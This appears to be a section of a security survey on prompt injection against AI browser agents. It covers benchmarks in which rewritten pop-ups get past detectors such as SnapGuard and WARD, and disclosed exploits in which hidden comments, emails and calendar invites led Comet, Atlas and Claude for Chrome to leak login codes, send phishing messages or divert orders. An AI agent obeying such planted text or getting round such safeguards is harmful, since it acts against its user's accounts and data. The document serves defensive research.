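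Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout were almost equally good at ranking attacked pages above harmless ones (average precision of 0.752 and 0.751). But Qwen both flagged the page and marked the right text in 42.6 per cent of attacks, while Llama did so in 4.7 per cent. Llama often reached the right verdict while marking unrelated parts of the page.

Lee and Choi then took attacks that each model had caught and rewrote the user's request to ask for what the model had quoted as suspicious. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the six, changed its verdict to harmless in 99.9 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-VL-32B in only 58.7 per cent. When they instead kept the request and replaced the planted text with something the user did want, GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict in 79.8 per cent of cases. It kept flagging the rest, probably because the harmless texts looked like the attacks they had replaced.

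### Checking the action

A guard that checks actions can block an attack without finding the injection. DeAction, for example, gives a model the user's task, the current screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the agent's proposed action, and the model decides whether the action serves the task. This can stop a click caused by an injection that no detector would find, such as one in an aria-label. But it still relies on a model to judge a page that the attacker may have written.

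Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, replace that judgement with fixed rules. Each type of action has a list of conditions. A click, for example, requires that the element exists, matches the task and comes from a safe source. Separate programs check these conditions using the DOM, the accessibility tree and the words read from the screenshot, and they don't accept the agent's model's own claims as evidence. The software then allows the action, asks the user or blocks it.

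The system took no unsafe actions in 200 complete tasks or in 120 browser tasks. The researchers put the upper limits on the true rates at 2.67 and 4.3 per cent, respectively. Without the comparison between channels, 40 per cent of the attacks that work by giving the model a false belief got through.

Comparing channels helps most when their errors are independent. If the DOM check wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false claims and the screenshot check wrongly accepts 4 per cent, both accept the same false claim only 0.2 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.04). Someone who posts a comment on a marketplace can rarely make both checks fail. But the owner of a hostile shop controls both the DOM and the pixels, so the errors are no longer independent, and the researchers accept that their calculation doesn't hold there. A harmful action would also get through if the list of conditions to check omitted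 a necessary one.

### Disguised pop-ups and attacks rewritten for each defence

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used AdaptiveVPI, their benchmark of pop-ups with ordinary wording and a harmful destination, to test all these types of defence except internal-state probes. They paired each of their six notices with each of three outcomes on ten websites, giving 180 pages for browser agents and 180 for computer-use agents. They tested each page three times, so every figure below comes from 540 runs. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B.

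The fixed attack used the same notices against every defence. In the adapted attack, the attacker knew what the defence inspected and how it decided, but had no access to its weights or code. For up to ten rounds, a language model used the defence's response to rewrite the pop-up's title, text and button label and to choose between permitted backgrounds. The destination and the user's task stayed the same. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that a single lucky round would not inflate the result.

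The table gives the share of runs that ended in compromise, meaning the agent requested the file, typed into the fake sign-in form or granted the permissions.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adapted | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
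| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning from WASP | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Four examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defences, adapted attacks compromised the browser agent in 91.99 per cent of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87 per cent. The fixed pop-ups already averaged about 81 and 78 per cent respectively, because most defences barely responded to them, so much of the attacks' success was not due to adaptation. Even the larger version of WARD did little, although it had stopped VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups. Three detectors from *WAInjectBench* flagged none of the fixed pages. One of them reads page text, so it could not have detected the notice on the browser agent's pages, where it appeared only in the screenshot.

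Rewriting also made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent. The image classifier from *WAInjectBench* had flagged none of the fixed pages, yet rewriting still raised the browser agent's compromise rate from 89.3 to 95.6 per cent. That rise of about 6 points is a rough estimate of the gain from better wording alone. Against SnapGuard, the rise was 65 points, which must come mostly from getting past the detector.

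The rates for the two earlier stages, diversion to the attacker's page and engagement with it, show where a defence acts. Both rates exclude the download pages, which need only one click. Without a defence, the browser agent always reached the attacker's page but engaged with it in only 84.7 per cent of runs, so about 15 per cent of these attacks stalled anyway. With SnapGuard and the fixed pages, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7 per cent of runs and never engaged with it. SnapGuard flagged the bare sign-in and permission pages as soon as they opened. All the remaining compromises were downloads, where the harm was done before any such page could appear.

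Pages that had worked on Qwen also worked unchanged on other models. Under the same defences, they compromised browser agents in 84.1 per cent of runs with Gemma-4-12B and 94.7 per cent with Muse-Glimmer-30B.

All three models are small and open, and the agents clicked about nine in ten pop-ups with no defence in place. The pop-ups also lay over still images of websites, where little else responded to a click. The results are good evidence that these defences add little against disguised requests, but they don't predict how often a larger model would be compromised on a working site. The attacker had only ten rounds and might do better with more. The addresses behind the buttons were placeholders on the test machine, so the benchmark can't show whether checking them against known malicious sites would help.

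### How plain borders looked like protection

SnapGuard's 15.9 per cent looks like strong protection until one asks why it raised its alarms. Nearly all of them came from the smoothness check. Let *g* be the change in brightness at a pixel compared with its neighbours. SnapGuard calculates the variance of *g* over the whole image:

*φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²*

The detector raises an alarm if *φ* is below 4,450. Its developers believed that injected content makes a page smoother, and they chose the limit so that few harmless pages would fall below it.

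The browser agent's screenshots in AdaptiveVPI had uniform borders, where *g* is zero. Take an invented page with a mean *g* of 40 and a mean *g²* of 11,600. Its score is 11,600 − 1,600 = 10,000, well above the limit. If the same page fills only 30 per cent of the screenshot and a plain border fills the rest, the score becomes

*0.3 × 11,600 − (0.3 × 40)² = 3,336*

and SnapGuard raises an alarm, although nothing on the page has changed. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that the borders pushed most of their attack pages below the limit, often before the agent had clicked anything.

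The borders may not be the whole explanation, since SnapGuard raised no alarm on the study's clean pages, but the study doesn't report whether those pages had the same borders. A tester can settle this by taking screenshots of clean and attacked pages in an identical frame and adding a version with a blank pop-up. If the detector flags the blank pop-up as often as the attack, it is reacting to the rendering. Testers should log which check raised each alarm, as this study did, because the success rate alone would have suggested that SnapGuard recognised the attack.

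### False alarms

Retraining a detector can stop a known attack but also make it flag many harmless pop-ups. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues trained WARD further on their own attack pages, and compromise by the fixed pop-ups fell to zero for both agents. They then replaced the notices with legitimate ones and removed the harmful destinations. The retrained detector flagged 38.9 per cent of these harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7 per cent for the browser agent, compared with 1.1 per cent before retraining. It also flagged more than 40 per cent of harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups. Retraining had apparently made it more likely to flag pop-ups in general. They report no new round of adapted attacks on the retrained version, so the zero applies only to the fixed pages.

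As with the model judges of attempted attacks, errors on harmless cases matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 pop-ups and 10 of them are malicious. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 38.9 per cent of the rest raises about 3,900 alarms, of which one in 390 is real. Users will switch the detector off if every alarm ends the task, and will soon approve without reading if it asks for approval instead.

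Small rates also add up over a page or a task. A combination of the *WAInjectBench* text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless comments and issues. A page in that test held 6.7 such passages on average, so if the errors are independent, the detectors wrongly flag

*1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 15.5 per cent*

of harmless pages. An agent whose screenshots each carry SnapGuard's 14 per cent risk would meet at least one false alarm in 78 per cent of ten-screenshot tasks, on the same assumption. Screenshots from one site resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, with the alarms bunched on certain sites.

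Tests of harmless pages are often too small to reveal false alarms. AdaptiveVPI tested a clean page and a page with a cookie banner for each of its ten websites, running each page three times. The detectors raised no alarms in these 60 runs, but the runs covered only 20 different pages. A detector that wrongly flags 14 per cent of pages would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. DeAction, however, raised alarms in 43 of the 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of the 60 with the computer-use agent. Only 30 of the 60 runs had a cookie banner, so at least 13 of the browser agent's alarms came on pages with no pop-up. AdaptiveVPI ran DeAction with Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model, and a stronger model might make fewer such mistakes.

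## Checking test results against exploits disclosed in commercial AI browsers

Security researchers have published working attacks on AI browsers since August 2025. In each one, an agent in a real product received an injection, followed it and did what the attacker wanted. Benchmark results should be consistent with these cases, but an exploit doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Researchers usually revise an attack until it works and publish that version, so even a product with a very low attack success rate can have a published exploit.

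Some flaws in AI browsers are ordinary software bugs that an injection test wouldn't find. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes one such bug, ClaudeBleed, which could let a malicious extension pose as Claude's own website and control the Claude for Chrome extension.

Most of the researchers also have a commercial interest. Brave makes a competing browser, and Zenity and LayerX sell security products. Microsoft partly funded the University of Washington's study, which included its browser.

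### Comments on public threads

The first widely discussed case concerned Perplexity's Comet. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described an attack that hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the thread and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, Comet sent part of the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the hidden instructions. It found the user's email address in her Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account.

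The attacker needed only a Reddit account, and the forum's own formatting hid the text. The post also mentions white text and HTML comments as ways to hide it on sites the attacker owns, but the demonstration used neither.

Brave was building its own agent, Leo, when it examined Comet. Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and changed the product, so the flaw was almost certainly real.

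The attack on Comet began with a request for a summary, a task that appears safer than replying to messages in VPI-Bench's email results. A low attack success rate on summaries therefore doesn't rule out serious harm. The attack also gives some support to tests that start the agent on the page containing the injection, since someone who clicks a summary button has already opened that page.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* (2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's Atlas through a comment on X. The user asks the agent to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. A comment under the post sends the agent to the attackers' site, which presents the attackers' instructions as steps in the sign-up. In one demonstration, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web and sent a phishing message to all the user's contacts. In the other, it put items in an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attackers'.

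Zenity calls this method intent collision, because the agent merges the user's request and the planted text into one plan. It closely resembles the task-aligned injections that Shapira and colleagues tested. A page that spelled out the instructions had worked on Comet, but Atlas recognised it and refused to continue. Zenity then revised the attack until it succeeded. In the AdaptiveVPI tests, detectors similarly stopped explicit requests but missed disguised ones.

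Zenity found four safeguards in Atlas that relied on judging whether something looked dangerous, and all four eventually failed. A fifth stopped the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. It held through several days of attempts, but the order still went through by a route that didn't use the button. A test that checked only for a click on the button would have passed that run, while a check of the order history would have shown the purchase.

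The researchers inferred these safeguards from Atlas's behaviour. For instance, Atlas was more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger screen, so they concluded that it examined pages one screenful at a time. If they are right, window size can change the measured attack success rate, so testers have to keep it constant and report it.

Zenity describes the attacks as zero-click, meaning the user doesn't have to click anything harmful. The attack still depends on the user giving the agent a task that leads it to the comment.

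### Emails and calendar invitations

In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the attack starts with an injection hidden in an email to someone who uses Anthropic's browser extension, so the user never has to visit an attacker's page. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user only had to ask Claude to summarise her latest emails. The researchers could then copy her inbox, share her Google Drive files with themselves, and take over her Slack and X accounts.

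This exploit is worse than anything in VPI-Bench's email cases, although both place the injection in an email. VPI-Bench used older models and visible injections, so the exploit doesn't confirm the benchmark's figures, but it does support testing email separately from web pages.

An earlier Zenity attack on Comet used a legitimate calendar invitation with an injection in it, CyberScoop reported in March 2026. Zenity Labs said in its press release that attackers could read local files and steal credentials. According to the news aggregator Particle News, one version could take over a user's 1Password vault if the password manager's browser extension was installed and unlocked. 1Password responded with an advisory and extra security options.

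Zenity presented attacks on Claude's extension, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft Edge at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. The two posts Zenity published the same day covered only Atlas and Claude, so the claims about Gemini and Edge are harder to check.

### Faint text, visible text and web addresses

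In Brave's second disclosure, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib attacked a Comet feature that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. This feature was separate from the agent loop. They hid instructions in the page in faint light blue text on a yellow background. They couldn't tell how Comet read the text because its code isn't public. They don't give the colour values, so the contrast ratio is unknown.

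In the *Repeat-After-Me* tests, similar faint text often worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro but never on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can be a serious threat to one product and harmless to another.

The same post describes a different weakness in the Fellou browser, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated visible page text as trusted. Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, even if she didn't ask for a summary. A test with only hidden text would have made Fellou look safer than it was.

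An injection can also be hidden in a page's web address. Cato Networks' HashJack attack did this with the address of a genuine pharmaceutical site, and AI browsers then displayed wrong medication doses. Comet, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were all susceptible, according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*. The attacker doesn't have to change the site, only get the user to open a particular link. A benchmark that scores only actions would miss this attack because the harm is a false answer.

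Two other disclosures used buttons and forms. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that the security company Guardio put an injection inside a fake CAPTCHA, a test meant to show that a visitor is human, and tried it on Comet. Fortune (2025) reports that just after Atlas launched, a social-media user showed that buttons with a hidden copy command could be used for a clipboard attack on it. The danger in that attack was the button's action, which an agent working from a screenshot can't see.

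### What seven AI browsers read

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested which parts of a page reach the agent in seven products (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Their method was similar to the harmless markers described earlier. They wrote a different animal into each part of a test page about a woman called Alice, then asked the browser which animals she likes. If the answer included donkeys, for example, the agent had received the text of a hidden element.

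The table shows some of the results. In the last column, the page asked the agent to type words into two boxes.

| Browser | Read a hidden element | Read a frame from another site | Read a password shown as dots | Typed what the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, visible part only | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | Yes | No | No | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes, visible part only | Yes | No |
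| Chrome with Gemini | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Hidden text can therefore deliver injections to only some products. A benchmark that places all its injections in hidden elements would record no successful attacks on Gemini and Comet, but only because the text never reached the models. Both products still read frames that an advertiser could fill.

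The paper doesn't say how the researchers hid the element. A browser that misses text with `display:none` may still read text with zero opacity, so a negative result applies only to the hiding method they used. A difference in hiding methods may also explain why Comet read the Reddit spoiler in 2025 but not the hidden element in 2026, although Perplexity could have changed the software in between.

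A "yes" in the table is stronger evidence than a "no". The researchers recorded a "yes" if the browser did something even once, and a "no" after at least three failed attempts in fresh chats. A browser that succeeds one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent).

The results for Atlas help explain the conflicting accounts of what input it received. In Agent Mode, it read hidden text and masked passwords, which a screenshot doesn't show. But it read only the visible part of a frame from another site, which suggests it relied on a screenshot there. Atlas seems to have read the same page through at least two channels, so a tester who checked only one would have missed some ways to deliver an injection.

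The last column isn't a full injection test, because the user told the agent to take any actions specified by the page, so an agent that typed the words was arguably obeying its user. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused this simple request, but the researchers point out that a more sophisticated injection could still succeed.

### The dispute over a complete attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also demonstrated data theft on Atlas. A page contained a frame from another site, and a simplified injection instructed the agent to summarise everything and enter the summary into a form, which sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing data from the page around it. This version is more realistic because most sites with private data don't let other sites display them in a frame, whereas ordinary pages often contain adverts in frames.

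Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for the same theft, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. They say they weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection is fair for the other three products but weaker for Atlas, where data did reach the attacker's server. By then, Zenity had also demonstrated the missing part with attacks delivered through a comment on X, which it reported to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 and OpenAI acknowledged in February.

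Perplexity's position is less clear. The paper says the company hadn't replied, but a later University of Washington press release says Perplexity, like OpenAI, declined the report. The press release gives no reason for Perplexity's decision.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies the same underlying problem and reports that attacks on several AI browsers spread false information and leaked data from one site to another.

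Limiting an agent to one tab doesn't stop an attack from reaching other sites. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read a second open tab, but in Zenity's attack it opened WhatsApp and Amazon itself. A tester therefore has to check which sites the agent can visit while logged in, as well as which tabs it can read.

### Attacks without a planted instruction

Some disclosed weaknesses involve no command. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when they answered questions. A phishing site could therefore give a false phone number for the user's bank, and the agent might repeat it weeks later with no record of its source. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who call this memory poisoning, saw the browsers combine facts from different sites but did not run an attack with false bank details. Benchmarks that reset everything before each run can't detect this problem.

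*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that research on AI browsers has concentrated on injections and overlooked tricks that criminals have long used on people. It lists 20 attacks, some traditional web attacks and others aimed at language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten web threats reappear, often in a stronger form, when untrusted page content can influence an agent. Fourteen of the attacks worked across four models from several companies.

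The paper treats the agent as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into misusing them. Because an agent can't reliably tell a genuine step in its task from a fraudulent one, an attacker can mislead it without giving it an order. AdaptiveVPI's ordinary-looking notices don't need to give orders either.

The claim that earlier work looked only at injections is slightly overstated, because *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* had already tested agents on manipulative pages. But the broader point is sound, because an agent that ignores every planted command can still type a password into a fake login page.

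### How vendors replied

The table gives the vendors' responses to the main disclosures, including BioShocking, a LayerX attack that makes agents leak passwords. The Next Web covered the attack in 2026 in *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

| Disclosure | Reported to vendor | Response | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | 25 July 2025 | Fixed on 27 July, but incompletely | Seemed fixed on 13 August; Brave later found it wasn't fully fixed |
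| Fellou, visible page text | 20 August 2025 | None given in Brave's post | Unknown |
| Comet, faint text in screenshots | 1 October 2025 | None given in Brave's post | Unknown |
| Comet, calendar invitation | 22 October 2025 | Fixed on 23 January 2026, but Zenity got past it | Patched on 13 February 2026 |
| Claude for Chrome, hidden text in email | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic classed it as "informative" | Unpatched in August 2026 |
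| Atlas, comment on X | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged it on 17 February | No patch; OpenAI has since retired Atlas |
| BioShocking, six products | October 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI fixed Atlas; Anthropic tried to fix its extension; Perplexity closed the report; Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply | LayerX says Anthropic's fix didn't hold |

Most of these accounts come from the researchers themselves and may leave out fixes that vendors made quietly. Simon Willison (2025), who writes about AI security on his weblog, found it unclear whether Perplexity and Fellou had fixed the problems described in Brave's October post.

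Comet's calendar flaw took 114 days to fix, and the first patch failed. When an exploit stops working after an update, the vendor may have blocked only its particular wording or route, so testers should try revised versions, as they would with any other defence.

Sahib, of Brave, claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

### Vendors' safeguards and claims

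Vendors combine training with limits on what the agent can do. Fortune reported that when Atlas launched, OpenAI offered a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user in control on sensitive sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that Anthropic blocks its extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google limits Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell how the browser determines which sites are related or whether a malicious page could affect the result.

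OpenAI also advises users not to give agents broad instructions, such as to handle all their email, according to Zenity Labs. The advice fits RedTeamCUA's results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the user's request was vague. Following it wouldn't have stopped the attacks on Atlas and Claude, which began with narrow requests to sign up for a newsletter and summarise some emails.

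In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said it was investing in automated attacks on its own agent, reinforcement learning and faster responses to new exploits.

The comparison with scams is reasonable, because an agent has to act on some of what it reads. It may also lower expectations of a product the company was selling at the time. Even if models can always be fooled, software can still limit the damage. *SPIDES* (2026) evaluates a design for controlling how information flows through a browser agent. It assumes that the attacker chooses the model's reply whenever the model's input contains untrusted content. A defence that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. The purchase button in Atlas was a simple limit of this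 kind, and it showed that every route to the same harm needs a limit.

A vendor's attack success rate can be compared with a benchmark's only if the vendor also reports how many attempts the attacker had, which channels the agent used, and which safeguards were on. The user's settings matter too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, for example, set Claude for Chrome to act without asking for approval, which Anthropic labels as high risk. Testing with approvals on would, in practice, measure a different product.

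### Which disclosed carriers the benchmarks cover

The next table compares the carriers in these exploits with the closest academic tests. The last two rows list carriers that researchers have tested but none of these exploits used.

| Carrier | Where it worked | Closest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a public thread | Comet, Atlas | WASP, RedTeamCUA | The exploits moved on to other sites where the user was logged in |
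| Text behind a spoiler tag | Comet | Hidden text in Wu and colleagues' 2024 study | That study hid text with page styles, which a commenter can't usually change |
| Hidden text in an email | Claude for Chrome | VPI-Bench emails | VPI-Bench's text is visible |
| Calendar invitation | Comet | TRAP, the Android test by Deivasigamani and colleagues | Neither tried to steal local files or passwords |
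| Faint text in a screenshot | Comet | *Repeat-After-Me* | It used documents instead of web pages |
| Visible text on the attacker's page | Fellou | VPI-Bench pop-ups | The exploit needed no pop-up |
| Fake test that the visitor is human | Comet | AdaptiveVPI | The notice lay over a still picture of a site |
| Web address | Copilot, Comet, Gemini | Link addresses in WASP | WASP scored actions, while the exploit changed an answer |
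| Frame from another site | Atlas | AdInject | AdInject wrote its adverts directly into the host page |
| False facts in chat history | Not yet shown as an attack | No close match | Needs several sessions |
| Computed pixel changes | None of these products | MIRAGE, WebMirage, AgentHijack | Needs the weights of the model or a close relative |
| Transparent form field | None of these products | EIA | Needs control of the site's code |

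Benchmarks cover most of the disclosed carriers in some form, but they usually stop the attack too early to reproduce what happened with Comet, Atlas and Claude, where the agent read an instruction in one place and acted on accounts somewhere else. *SPIDES* criticises WASP for limiting each user's task to a single website and for testing only attackers who are malicious users of that site. To reproduce the Comet attack safely, a tester would need connected copies of at least a forum, a mailbox and an account page, with the same invented user logged in to all of them.

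None of the disclosed exploits used computed pixel changes, which fits the low rates at which such attacks transfer to closed models. *Harness Matters* (2026), which compares agents' security across different software, argues that these attacks are too closely tied to particular models to be a main practical risk. The disclosures support this for now, but they only show what researchers did, and researchers had no reason to spend an hour computing an image when a plain-text comment worked. An attacker might have more reason to do so once plain text stops working, or if a browser uses an open model to read images.
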